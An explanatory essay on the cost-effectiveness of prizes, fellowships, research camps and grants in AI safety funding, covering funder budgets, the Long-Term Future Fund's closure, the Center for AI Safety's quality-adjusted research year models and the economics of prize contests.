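# The Cost-Effectiveness of Prizes, Fellowships and Research Camps in AI Safety

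## What do prizes, fellowships, camps and grants each pay for?

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. The harm could come from misuse, accidents, or systems pursuing goals their makers never intended. The research includes experiments on the inner workings of language models and methods for testing and supervising AI systems. Many funders also count research on law and policy.

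AI companies pay for some AI safety research, and much of the rest depends on donations. Donors who want more of it have to choose between paying for a finished result, some months of a person's time, or a first try at the work for people who might later do it for a living. The four main ways they fund these things are prizes, fellowships, camps and grants.

### Who gets the money, and when

A prize pays for finished work. The funder promises the money in advance and pays it only for work that meets a stated standard or that judges rank best. The total prize money is called the purse, which excludes the cost of running the contest. In the AI Alignment Prize, which a few volunteers launched on the web forum LessWrong in 2017, people published new writing on AI alignment (the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend), and after the deadline the judges awarded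 money to the entries they thought best. Someone who spent two months on an essay and won nothing was not paid for that time. The funder takes a smaller risk, because if the rules promise money to the best entry, the funder has to pay even when that entry is poor.

A fellowship pays a selected person to do research for a period and usually provides a mentor, an office and computing resources. The best-known one in AI safety is MATS (originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars). Fellows receive their stipend whether or not the project succeeds, so the funder bears the risk of failed research. Fellows also give up the job or degree they could have pursued in those months.

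In a research camp, newcomers work in teams on a short project, often part-time and with little or no pay. AI Safety Camp has run such projects since 2018. Most of a camp's budget goes to its organisers, although its largest input is the participants' time. The funder therefore loses very little money if a project fails, and most of the loss is the team's spare time.

An individual grant funds one person or a small team to do a proposed piece of work or a period of study, with no programme around it. For years, applicants usually went to the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund started in 2017. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a summer 2026 digest of the field's funders, lists the fund's grants as ranging from $5,000 to $200,000. The funder bears the risk here too, and has to judge the applicant without the months of contact that a programme provides.

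| Mechanism | Who gets the money | When | What it pays for | Who bears most of the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | Winners | After the work | A result | Entrants | AI Alignment Prize |
| Fellowship | Fellows, plus programme staff | Before and during the work | Research time with support | Funder | MATS |
| Research camp | Mostly the organisers | Before and during the work | Team projects for newcomers | Participants, in unpaid time | AI Safety Camp |
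| Individual grant | One person or a small team | Usually before the work | A proposed project or period of study | Funder | Long-Term Future Fund |

Economists call money paid before the work push funding and money paid after it pull funding. Prizes are pull funding, while fellowships, camps and grants are push funding. Which does better depends a good deal on whether the funder can describe the wanted result in advance. Grants can also pay for fellowships and camps. A donor to MATS, for example, makes an ordinary grant to the organisation, whose staff then choose the fellows. The donor's choice of mechanism therefore partly determines who selects the recipients.

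### Cost-effectiveness and three ways to get it wrong

Cost-effectiveness is the amount of good done per dollar spent. For example, paint that costs twice as much per tin but covers three times as much wall is more cost-effective.

AI safety research has no natural unit for comparing what different grants achieve. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, has proposed one, the quality-adjusted research year, but most grantmakers (the people who find, investigate and recommend grants) don't use it. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide that draws on interviews with grantmakers, describes decisions based mostly on rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the outcomes of similar past grants. Grantmakers make explicit estimates for smaller questions, such as how many people will attend a conference. The guide discloses that 80,000 Hours gets most of its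 money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field. Across its giving as a whole, Coefficient has aimed for each dollar to help people at least 2,000 times as much as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. But that target only helps to choose between a prize and a fellowship if someone can estimate how much good each will do, which is hard in AI safety.

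Even with an agreed unit, dividing cost by the number of units can mislead, partly because it gives the average cost rather than the marginal cost, which is the cost of one more unit. A donor deciding what to do with the next dollar needs the marginal cost, which can be far below or far above the average. For example, a coach that costs $400 to hire and carries 40 people costs $10 a head on average. One more passenger costs almost nothing if a seat is free, but if the coach is full, adding one means hiring a second coach. Fellowships are similar in that they have offices to rent and a limited supply of good mentors. Last year's budget divided by last year's number of fellows may therefore be a poor guide to what another $100,000 would buy.

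The counterfactual impact of a grant is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. Counting everything that happened after the money arrived can overstate that impact by a large factor. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a fellowship spends $1 million and 20 of its alumni go on to do AI safety research. Dividing the spending by all 20 gives $50,000 per researcher. If 15 of them would have entered the field anyway, the fellowship added five researchers, and the cost per additional researcher is $200,000.

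Funders can rarely observe what would have happened without a grant, so they rely on accounts from the people involved. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours about seed money for two researchers who were leaving a major AI company to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and she thinks a slower decision would probably have meant no grant. Her account is plausible, but her employer made the grant. The same guide also describes adverse selection, where a proposal that nobody else has funded may be one that several people considered and rightly turned down. Funding such a proposal would score very well on counterfactual impact, because nothing would have happened without the grant, but it would still be a bad grant.

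Grantmakers generally believe that the results of AI safety funding are heavy-tailed, meaning that a small share of the people and projects funded accounts for a large share of the total value. Book sales can follow the same pattern: among a hundred new novels, one bestseller can outsell the other ninety-nine together. 80,000 Hours argues that a single big success could more than pay for the rest of a grantmaker's bets. If so, the typical participant in a camp or fellowship would be a poor guide to the programme's value, and the average from a cohort of thirty would depend heavily on whether it happened to include one of the few people who produce most of the value. Small follow-up surveys would also be much weaker evidence than they look.

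### The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund

In August 2026 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund announced that they were stepping back and closing it. Since 2017 the fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000 each. The announcement, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, divides the remaining money between about $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, which the outgoing managers will allocate, and about $0.9 million to seed a successor.

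The stated reasons concern the mechanism as well as the people. Few others made AI safety grants when the fund began, but several now run large programmes. The managers had other work they thought was more valuable. Grants to individuals also turned out to be legally awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. According to the announcement, the grants that most excited its writer often took disproportionate staff time and created disproportionate risk, and this had begun to shape which grants seemed worth considering. Individual grants cost more than they appear to, because they come without an office or a programme team but still take up the time of the funder's lawyers and operations staff.

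EA Funds, the grantmaking arm of the same charity, opened the Transformative AI Fund at the same time, with a new full-time team. The fund's page, *Transformative AI Fund*, puts typical grants at $10,000 to $150,000. The fund still accepts applications from individuals and pays for researchers' training, but it now puts more emphasis on starting new organisations. EA Funds says the field has plenty of fellowships and courses that develop people, but far fewer programmes that create organisations to employ them. It gives no figures for this claim and has an interest in promoting its fund. If the claim is right, an additional fellowship place is worth less than it was a few years ago, because more graduates will compete for the same jobs.

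### A large pool of money and few people to place it

The Long-Term Future Fund was always small next to the field's biggest donors, and the gap has widened quickly. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI safety giving totaled around $9 million in 2017. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). Coefficient expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

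The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives the best overview of the other funders. Its figures are often guesses from public information, and it counts some money twice, once when a large funder gives it to a smaller one and again when the smaller one passes it on. By its count, the funders with a clear figure for 2025 gave roughly $540 million, about $400 million of it from Coefficient. (This is higher than Coefficient's own figure because it covers a different set of grants.) Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, was second with $60 million. The expected sums for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion, but several are uncertain. For example, the $350 million for Longview comes from doubling half a year's growth.

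Much more money may come from the staff of AI companies, especially Anthropic, whose seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. In March 2026 Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the pledge at $37.8 billion. By November the company had gone public, and KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story, valued the pledge at $112 billion at the offering price. The sum could also shrink, because it depends on the share price and the founders remain free to withdraw, as Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

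It is also unclear how much of this would reach AI safety. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that the new AI fortunes could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropy, but that covers every cause. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, accepted a figure of around $40 billion a year if donors spend a tenth of their assets annually. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), he said they had "basically no idea" how large his own organisation would become. According to Transformer, very rich people have often given modestly for years because they are busy and have not worked out what to fund. The tens of billions are therefore a forecast, and less certain than the money in the 2026 budgets, which is fairly solid.

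Many grantmakers think they are now limited more by staff than by money. Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists a little over 100 full-time staff across all the funders it covers, 70 of them at Coefficient. A low-confidence estimate from March 2026 puts the number of people worldwide who investigate and recommend grants at 30 to 60. Divided among them, $1.8 billion a year would be $30 million to $60 million each.

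In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a job advertisement, Coefficient managing director Luke Muehlhauser wrote that a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year. If Coefficient hired one person fewer, he wrote, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. The writer Scott Alexander raised a good objection. He could name five established organisations that could each use another $10 million immediately, and another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, hires temporary evaluators who direct millions after a month or two of looking around. If that works, Coefficient may not need so many specialists.

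Muehlhauser replied that some of those organisations want donors other than Coefficient, that others could use more money but not well enough to clear the bar, and that some were waiting in the queue. More important, most of the new staff's time would go into finding founders for projects that don't yet exist, which takes far more hours per dollar than answering applications. His reply answers part of the objection, but it also means that the shortage depends on which grants one wants to make, since small grants to unknown people take much more time than renewing a large grant to a proven organisation. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, written in a personal capacity by one of the Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing managers, argues that hours of evaluation are not the largest bottleneck. It argues that the ability to notice important ideas that others underrate is scarcer,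 and that people develop this ability by doing research or running organisations, and seldom by assessing grants full-time.

Grants, fellowships and prizes take up very different amounts of a funder's scarce attention. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient made 226 grants totalling $400 million in 2025, and Manifund, an open platform for small grants, made 234 totalling $6 million. They made nearly the same number of decisions, but the average grant was about $1.8 million at Coefficient and $26,000 at Manifund. A funder giving away $10 million in individual grants of $40,000 would have to make 250 of them. It could instead give the $10 million to a fellowship programme in a single decision, and the programme's staff and mentors would then choose among the applicants. With a prize, judges choose among the entries after they have been submitted.

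## Can such different programmes be measured on one scale?

A funder can put a prize, a student group and a scientist's salary on one scale, but only after deciding how much an hour of one person's research is worth compared with an hour of another's. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published models that do this. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* covers a prize and two conference events for working researchers. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers four programmes for students. Both compare the programmes with paying a researcher's salary.

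The models leave out research camps such as AI Safety Camp and research fellowships such as MATS. They do include the Atlas Fellowship, but that was a ten-day programme for high-school students. The models therefore can't show which of the four mechanisms is best. They are more useful for showing how such a comparison works and which assumptions most affect the result.

### The quality-adjusted research year

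The common unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of research (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a machine-learning research scientist of average ability. The scientist works now, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to AI safety as adversarial robustness, which is research on keeping AI systems reliable when they are given inputs designed to fool them. Health economists use a similar unit, the quality-adjusted life year, to compare treatments as different as a hip replacement and a course of drugs.

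The modellers convert all other research into QARYs with exchange rates. For example, they would trade one hour of a professor's research for ten hours of a scientist's, so a professor's hour counts ten times as much. The number of QARYs that one participant produces over a career is:

QARYs per participant = ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × scientist-equivalence × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) dt

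The integral adds up the value of the person's research from the start of the programme until 60 years later. It has seven factors:

- Labour is the share of a full working year that the person spends on research.
- Scientist-equivalence is the weight for the person's job. A research scientist counts as 1, a professor as 10, and an engineer or PhD student as 0.1. After graduation a former PhD student counts as about 0.67 on average, because some become scientists or professors.
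- Ability is the person's research ability relative to the machine-learning average, which is 1.
- Relevance is the value of the topic relative to adversarial robustness. Topics that the Center thinks have little to do with safety get 0.
- Productivity is the person's output relative to their own peak. Someone midway through a PhD is at about half.
- The time discount lowers the value of later research by 20 per cent a year.
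- The probability of staying in AI allows for people who leave the profession.

Because the factors are multiplied together, a tenfold error in any one of them causes a tenfold error in the result. A programme's benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it, so the unit already accounts for counterfactual impact. The programme's score is its benefit divided by its cost in millions of dollars.

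*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* starts with a hypothetical example. A programme spends $100,000 on 100 average scientists, who will all do research for another 60 years. The programme leads each of them to spend 1 per cent of their research time on adversarial robustness, when otherwise none would have worked on anything relevant to safety. That gives 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 QARYs per person and 60 QARYs in total. Since the programme costs $100,000, it produces 600 QARYs per $1 million.

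The result is the same if one scientist switches topic completely and the other 99 carry on as before. Cheap programmes can therefore score very well in these models. A programme that costs $1,000 per person only has to change one career in a hundred, because that career lasts 60 years.

### The scores

The Trojan Detection Challenge was a contest at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Trojans are hidden behaviours planted in an AI system that appear only in response to a particular trigger. The contest had a budget of $65,000, including $50,000 in prize money.

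| Programme | Cost | Benefit in QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social (an informal event for researchers) | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Hypothetical prize on power aversion | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Hypothetical cheaper workshop | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge (a prize) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
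| Salary of a talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding for a talented PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The social scores more than 6,000 times as high as the Atlas Fellowship. Much of that gap comes from the cost per person, which was about $15 for the social. The models' early figures for Atlas imply roughly 110 participants at about $80,000 each. The same calculation gives about $2,000 each for the undergraduate stipends.

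The two salaries are the closest items in the table to individual grants. The modellers assume that the scientist is ten times as able as the average researcher and switches to trojans, which the Center rates at 10, from a topic with no relevance. Multiplying the two tens gives 100 QARYs, which small deductions for discounting and productivity reduce to 84. The PhD student's estimate starts from the same 100 and is multiplied by 0.1 for the job, about 0.5 for productivity, 5 for the years of funding and about 0.5 for discounting. The result is 12.5, or 8.7 with the models' more exact inputs.

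The modellers count only the work done during the funded period for salaries, but for the prize and the events they count changes in what people study over the rest of their careers. If a scientist spends a paid year on trojans and then stays in the field for another decade, the modellers count only the paid year. This favours the prize, although the scientist's assumed tenfold ability favours the salaries.

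### How the Trojan Detection Challenge got its score

The modellers built up each score in stages, adding more of the factors each time. These are the scores of the prize and the two events after each stage, in QARYs per $1 million:

| Stage | Trojan Detection Challenge | NeurIPS workshop | NeurIPS social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real costs and numbers of people | 1,800 | 3,100 | 34,000 |
| Weights for different jobs | 690 | 6,500 | 77,000 |
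| Relevance of topics | 5,500 | 47,000 | 394,000 |
| Productivity, leaving AI and discounting | 390 | 3,300 | 29,000 |

In the first row, each person still produces 0.6 QARYs, as in the invented example, and the contest produces 120 QARYs in total. This implies about 200 entrants, at a cost of $325 each. That is a third of the cost per person in the example, so the score is three times as high.

The modellers assumed that the number of entrants depends on how much each can expect to win, which is the purse divided by the number of entrants. Each additional entrant lowers that amount and makes entering less attractive, so the modellers solved for the number at which entry levels off. A purse of $50,000 split among 200 people averages $250 each, which is very little for skilled technical work, so most entrants must have had other reasons to take part.

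The job weights have the largest effect on how the prize compares with the events. Many of the prize's entrants were engineers, each counted as a tenth of a scientist, so the weights cut its score by more than half. The events drew more professors, so the weights roughly double the events' scores. The social goes from scoring 19 times as high as the prize to about 110 times as high. These weights seem hard to defend for a contest to build working detectors, since engineers may be the people who are good at that.

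The relevance stage multiplies the prize's score by eight. The modellers suppose that scientists, professors and PhD students who entered were already spending half their research time on trojans, with a relevance of 10. They spent the other half on topics with a relevance of 0.1, so their average was 5.05. After the contest, 2 per cent of their research shifts to trojans, which raises the average to 5.15. (The modellers expect no lasting change among the engineers.)

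For a scientist, a gain of 0.1 QARYs a year over 60 years adds up to 6 QARYs before discounting. Two full weeks of work on the contest would add only about 0.2. Most of the score at this stage therefore comes from the small shift in what entrants study for the rest of their careers. Nobody measured this shift, which is assumed to be 2 per cent. If it were 1 per cent, the final score could drop to around 200, close to the 170 for the scientist's salary.

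The models give no value to the winning entries. A contest that produces an excellent trojan detector gets the same score as one that produces nothing usable, if the same people spend the same hours on it and change their later work by the same amount. This is a serious gap for prizes, which are supposed to pay for results. The modellers accept that other measures, such as highly cited papers, may suit some programmes better. Their unit also gives no value to work by politicians or lobbyists, so it would be a poor measure of a policy fellowship.

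The last stage has the largest effect on the prize's score, cutting it by a factor of 14. Most of that reduction comes from discounting. At 20 per cent a year, 60 equal years of research are worth only about five years of research today, a twelvefold cut. The scores of the workshop and the social also fall by a factor of about 14, so the prize's position relative to them hardly changes.

### A more important topic and a smaller purse

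The modellers also scored an imaginary contest on power aversion, research on getting AI systems to avoid seeking power. The contest resembles the Trojan Detection Challenge but offers $15,000 less in awards, and the Center rates its topic at 100, ten times as high as trojans. It scored 9,900, about 25 times as high as the real contest.

Ten times the relevance makes the benefit about ten times as large, and the lower cost raises the score by another factor of 1.3, which together explain a 13-fold rise. The remaining factor of about two probably reflects what entrants would have been doing anyway. Half of the research by non-engineers in the real contest was already on trojans, so about half of the 2 per cent shift changed nothing. If almost nobody were working on power aversion, nearly all of the shift would be a real change.

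A sensible lesson for prize designers is to pick an important topic that few of the likely entrants already study. But the high score is not evidence that power aversion is the right topic, because it follows from the rating of 100 that the Center chose. The calculation also assumes that organisers could write a contest on power aversion that people would enter as readily as one on trojans. That could be difficult, since a contest needs rules for deciding who has won, and it is easier to check whether a detector found a planted trojan than whether an AI system is averse to power.

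Awards for papers made up $100,000 of the workshop's $110,000 budget. Some went to researchers who added an analysis of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe) to their paper's appendix. The modellers estimated that the workshop produced 360 QARYs, and would have produced 250 with $75,000 less in awards. The extra $75,000 therefore bought about 110 QARYs, or roughly 1,500 per $1 million, less than half the workshop's average of 3,300.

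If this is right, the workshop could have cut its awards by three-quarters and kept more than two-thirds of its benefit. But this result depends on how many people stay away when awards shrink. The modellers set that relationship very informally, using survey answers about the real budget and intuition for everything else. They warn readers to treat it with "healthy skepticism".

A programme can also score highly without being able to use much money. The social cost $5,200, and spending $1 million on one evening would not produce 29,000 QARYs. The modellers expect socials to scale much less well than workshops or prizes, and they recommend that a funder with a large budget support a mix of programmes.

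### How good are the inputs?

The modellers call their assumptions "first-pass guesses, not truths set in stone". Most came from people with experience of the programmes, who thought briefly about each one. The modellers then adjusted the guesses to make them consistent and reconcile them with the views of the Center's staff. Nobody surveyed participants before and after a programme to see whether their research had changed.

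The Center was also rating its own programmes, the workshop and the summer course, and the modellers discuss the prize and the social as parts of its portfolio too. This is a reason for caution, although not all the results favour the Center. The summer course has the second-lowest score in the table, and the Center had already replaced it. The organisers of the Atlas Fellowship were too busy when the modellers tried to consult them, so the modellers leaned towards optimism where they were very unsure. Atlas still came last, but it got no credit for its aims other than technical AI safety research.

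The relevance ratings matter most when people disagree about which research is useful. The modellers point out that two plausible views of relevance could change a programme's estimated impact by a factor of a thousand. On their scale, moving someone from a useless topic to one rated 10 is worth the same as a 1 per cent chance of moving them to one rated 1,000. The ratings for trojans and power aversion reflect the Center's own opinions about AI risk. A reader who rates trojans at 1 would divide the prize's score by roughly ten, and the scores for the two salaries as well, because the models assume those people also work on trojans. The prize would still beat the salaries but would fall much further behind the events.

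The social's score is the hardest to believe. A reader who examined the published code worked out that the models give the social about half a QARY per attendee, and found this surprisingly high. The social raises the relevance of an average attendee's research from 0.206 to 0.257, a gain of about 0.05. The job weights multiply that gain by about 2.2, because professors count so heavily, and multiplying again by a discounted career of a little over four years gives roughly 0.5.

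This calculation counts anyone who stayed for more than five minutes as an attendee. A few people plausibly met a collaborator there or heard about a problem they later worked on. But the models assume that the average attendee's research becomes 25 per cent more relevant and stays that way for decades. I would want evidence for that, and the only support is the judgement of people involved. If the effect were a hundred times smaller, the social would be less cost-effective than the prize but still more cost-effective than a scientist's salary, because it cost so little.

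Another reader asked the modellers how they had estimated the number of people who changed topics. They replied that they had asked practitioners what participants worked on before and after. They called this "far from a perfect process" and said better methods might well give different numbers. They also argued that the comparison between the three professional programmes depends little on these estimates, because the assumed effects on people's research differ by a factor of only about two, while the cost per person differs by a factor of about 20 and the average job weight by a factor of about seven.

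The reader objected that the effects look similar because the modellers assumed they were, and I think this is right. If workshops changed a hundred times as many careers as socials, the ranking would reverse.

*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* tests how the scores change with less controversial inputs, such as wages, hours per entry and the mix of senior and junior people. The scores of the prize and the workshop stay fairly stable, but the social's score is less stable because higher labour costs can use up its tiny budget before anyone attends. These tests are reassuring about the arithmetic, but they don't cover the size of the effect on people's research. To estimate that better, the modellers suggest comparing participants' research records before and after a programme with those of similar people who did not take part.

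The salary comparison has its own weakness, the assumption that the funded scientist is ten times as able as average. A reader of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* looked for this assumption in the code, found every ability setting equal to one, and asked where the ten came from. Nobody answered in the discussion. With average ability, the scientist's salary would score about 17, below the summer course. The modellers themselves doubt that anyone can predict research ability very well in advance, which matters a great deal if a few researchers produce most of the value.

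### The research discount rate

The modellers value research done a year from now 20 per cent less than research done today, because new topics in machine learning often grow exponentially at first and a good researcher has more influence in a field of three people than in a field of 300. They guess that if mechanistic interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, had started a year earlier, it would have 20 per cent more researchers. They also consider a 30 per cent discount plausible, and people who expect very powerful AI soon have a further reason to choose a high rate.

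At a discount rate of 20 per cent a year, an undergraduate who might finish a PhD in about eight years would then produce research worth only a sixth as much per year as research done today. Even an endless career starting now would be worth no more than five years of research done today. One estimate for AI Safety Camp, based on $30,000 per new researcher, fell from 333 QARYs per $1 million to about 75 after a commenter pointed out the five-year limit and the low weight for engineers.

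Other people think that later research is worth more, because the most useful safety work may need AI systems and concepts that do not exist yet. Someone who believes that research gains 20 per cent in value each year would give up a full year of research today for less than a quarter of a year in eight years' time, whereas someone using the modellers' rate would want six years. The two views differ by a factor of about 26 on the value of the same future PhD graduate.

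The modellers reply that researchers can already study deception and power-seeking in existing language models, and that tests and benchmarks stay useful when AI designs change. This is a good argument against waiting, but it doesn't establish a rate as high as 20 per cent. Their argument about small fields applies better to new topics than to established ones. If hundreds of people already work on a topic, a researcher who joins this year instead of next probably changes its direction very little.

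The rate matters little for choosing between the prize, the workshop and the social, since all three affect people already doing research. It matters much more for choosing between professionals and students. Among the student programmes, the university group ranks first at very high rates, because some of its members are already PhD students, and ties for last at very low rates. A high rate reduces Atlas's estimated cost-effectiveness the most because its participants were still at school.

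### If AI systems take over alignment research

The formula counts research by people over the next 60 years, but AI systems may do much of the research in that period. A human research year in 2036 could be worth far less than the models imply if AI systems replace human researchers, or far more if they make human researchers more productive.

At a 20 per cent discount rate, a research year ten years from now is worth 11 per cent of one today. If AI systems took over completely at that point and further human research added nothing, a researcher who starts today would lose about 11 per cent of the discounted value of a long career, because most of that value comes in the first ten years. An undergraduate who starts research in eight years would lose about 64 per cent. If the takeover came after five years, the researcher would lose about a third of the value and the undergraduate would lose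 all of it.

A funder who is unsure when human alignment research will stop being useful can treat this as a yearly risk. A 10 per cent chance each year raises a 20 per cent discount rate to an effective 28 per cent. A research year ten years away is then worth less than 4 per cent of one today. This would reduce the estimated value of programmes for schoolchildren and undergraduates much more than that of a prize for working researchers.

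But people may still have to choose the questions, check the results and decide whether an AI system is safe to use. If AI tools let one researcher do ten times as much useful work in 2036, that would almost exactly cancel ten years of discounting. Training newcomers now could then be a very good investment, if they learn skills that remain scarce. The case for long training programmes therefore depends heavily on what people will still be needed for, which a single discount rate doesn't show.

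### Welfare estimates and career surveys

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built a model with a much broader scale, total welfare, on which users can compare projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk reduction. Users supply the uncertain values, and the software runs the calculation many times with different draws from them. A donor could use it to compare a safety prize with malaria nets, but would first have to estimate how much the prize reduces the chance of a catastrophe. The Center's modellers chose research years partly to avoid that estimate, which requires even stronger assumptions than theirs.

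In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya writes that she has no rigorous way to compare funding research directly with funding programmes that bring people into the field. Her team at Coefficient Giving funds such programmes and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In 2023 the team surveyed 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, and asked for the four most important influences on their careers. University groups appeared in 25 per cent of the answers, and the Atlas Fellowship and MATS in 2 per cent each.

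Student groups do better than Atlas in both the survey and the Center's models. The survey at least draws on the memories of the people whose careers changed, which is better than asking organisers to guess. But it doesn't account for cost, and older or larger programmes had more chances to appear in it. It also covers only people who ended up in or near the field, so it can't show how many members of a student group went on to do something else.

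## When is it better to pay for results than for people?

The Center for AI Safety's models give no value to a contest's winning entries, so they can't show when a funder should pay for results. Economists have more direct evidence, though most of it is about farm machines, programming puzzles and medical research. The answer depends largely on what the funder knows before the work starts and on who can afford to work unpaid.

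### What the funder needs to know in advance

Prizes are most useful when nobody can tell who will succeed. In 1418, the office in charge of building Florence's cathedral wanted the widest and tallest dome in the world, a problem that had been open for 50 years, and invited designs from anyone. It chose one by Filippo Brunelleschi, a goldsmith and clockmaker. A committee that funded only experienced builders might never have considered him. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) cites the competition as an early example of an open contest.

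Delaney points out in *AI safety prizes* that applicants also know things about themselves that they can't easily prove. Someone who has privately half-solved a problem can enter a contest without first convincing a grantmaker.

The funder also needs a cheap way to check the result. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for software that made its film recommendations 10 per cent better, and 5,169 people and teams entered. The British prize of 1714 for finding longitude at sea went less smoothly. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) recounts that John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s but had to wait until 1773 for part of his money, after a bitter dispute over the conditions.

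Finally, entrants must be able to finance themselves. A company can usually do this, but a recent graduate with rent to pay often can't. Even someone with savings might refuse to do work that costs them $15,000 for a one-in-ten chance of winning $200,000. Their winnings would average $20,000, but nine times out of ten they would lose the $15,000.

With a grant, the funder can spread that risk over many projects. Grants also suit work whose goal nobody can specify. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) contrasts research with fitting car windscreens, where an employer can count each worker's output and pay for it. Measures of research output are much noisier, and paying researchers by them can push people towards whatever is easy to count.

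Prizes also give entrants a reason to keep their early results secret, so several teams may repeat the same failed experiment. Delaney suggests offering smaller prizes for partial results, provided the winners share those results.

By these tests, much AI safety work suits grants better. Delaney thinks the most promising area for prizes is compute verification, or checking what the chips in a data centre are doing. A funder could specify a device that lets a data centre run AI models but not train new ones, and set a maximum price. For AI control (keeping an AI system safe even if it has harmful goals), it could run a contest for a weak model that catches a strong model's harmful actions with a stated reliability. Delaney doubts that anyone could write such a specification for alignment as a whole, and thinks policy research is a poor fit for prizes because its quality is so subjective.

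This seems about right, but a clear specification isn't enough to justify a prize. If only three firms could build the chip device, the funder could ask each for a proposal and hire the firm with the best one.

### Why entrants can spend more than the purse

Suppose a contest has a purse of $50,000, every entrant has the same chance of winning, and an entry takes $1,000 worth of time. With ten entrants, each can expect $5,000 on average, so more people join. With 25, each can expect $2,000, which still makes entering worthwhile. Entry stops at 50 people, when the expected award has fallen to $1,000, exactly what an entry costs. If V is the purse, n the number of entrants and c the cost of an entry, this gives:

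V / n = c, so n = V / c, and total spending = n × c = V

The 50 entrants together put in time worth $50,000 to win $50,000 in prize money, so on average they break even. Doubling the prize money would attract 50 more people, who would also break even on average.

Entrants can spend time worth more than the purse if they also enter for other reasons. Suppose each gets $600 worth of enjoyment, learning or reputation from entering. The expected award then has to cover only the other $400 of their time, so 125 people enter and spend time worth $125,000. Overconfidence has a similar effect. If entrants get no such benefit but all think their chance of winning is twice as good as it is, 100 people enter and spend time worth $100,000.

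Karim Lakhani, who studies contests at Harvard Business School, told Xconomy (2009) that people in most competitions spend far more than they can make back. He thinks they also care about status, fun and testing themselves against others.

Entrants can also spend less in total than the purse. Few people may hear about the contest or have the skills to enter, and cautious people enter only if their expected award is well above their costs. Entry stops when the last person to join expects to break even, so entrants with unusually good odds expect to win more than they spend.

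Entrants choose how hard to work as well as whether to enter. In a standard economic model with n entrants and a prize of V, each entrant's chance of winning equals their share of total spending, and each does best by spending V(n − 1)/n². For a $50,000 prize, two entrants would spend $12,500 each and ten would spend $4,500 each. Total spending rises from $25,000 to $45,000, but each entrant spends almost two-thirds less. That could be worse for a funder who needs one excellent solution.

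### XPRIZE, DARPA and the vaccine commitment

The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a three-person craft to space twice within two weeks, and a team won it in 2004. Brunt and colleagues write that 26 teams together spent more than $100 million competing for it. Advocates of prizes often cite this figure, but Brunt and colleagues give no source. Calculating it would require adding up each team's private spending, so it is best treated as a rough estimate.

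If the figure is right, the funder got ten dollars of work for every dollar it paid. But the $10 million only moved from the funder to the winner, whereas the $100 million paid for engineers and materials that other projects could have used. Society gained only if the contest produced more than $100 million of value. Some of the losing teams' work may have been useful later, but the teams probably also duplicated a lot of each other's work.

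A high ratio of team spending to prize money doesn't show that a contest succeeded, either, because the ratio can be high even when nobody wins. Teams reportedly invested more than $420 million trying to win Google's moon-landing prize, which expired without a winner.

For an AI safety funder, the value of the work a prize attracts depends on what the entrants would otherwise have done. Suppose a $1 million prize attracts $10 million worth of work. If the entrants would otherwise have worked on online advertising, the field gains nearly all of it. If nine-tenths of the work comes from people who would have done equally good safety research anyway, the field gains only $1 million worth, no more than the funder paid.

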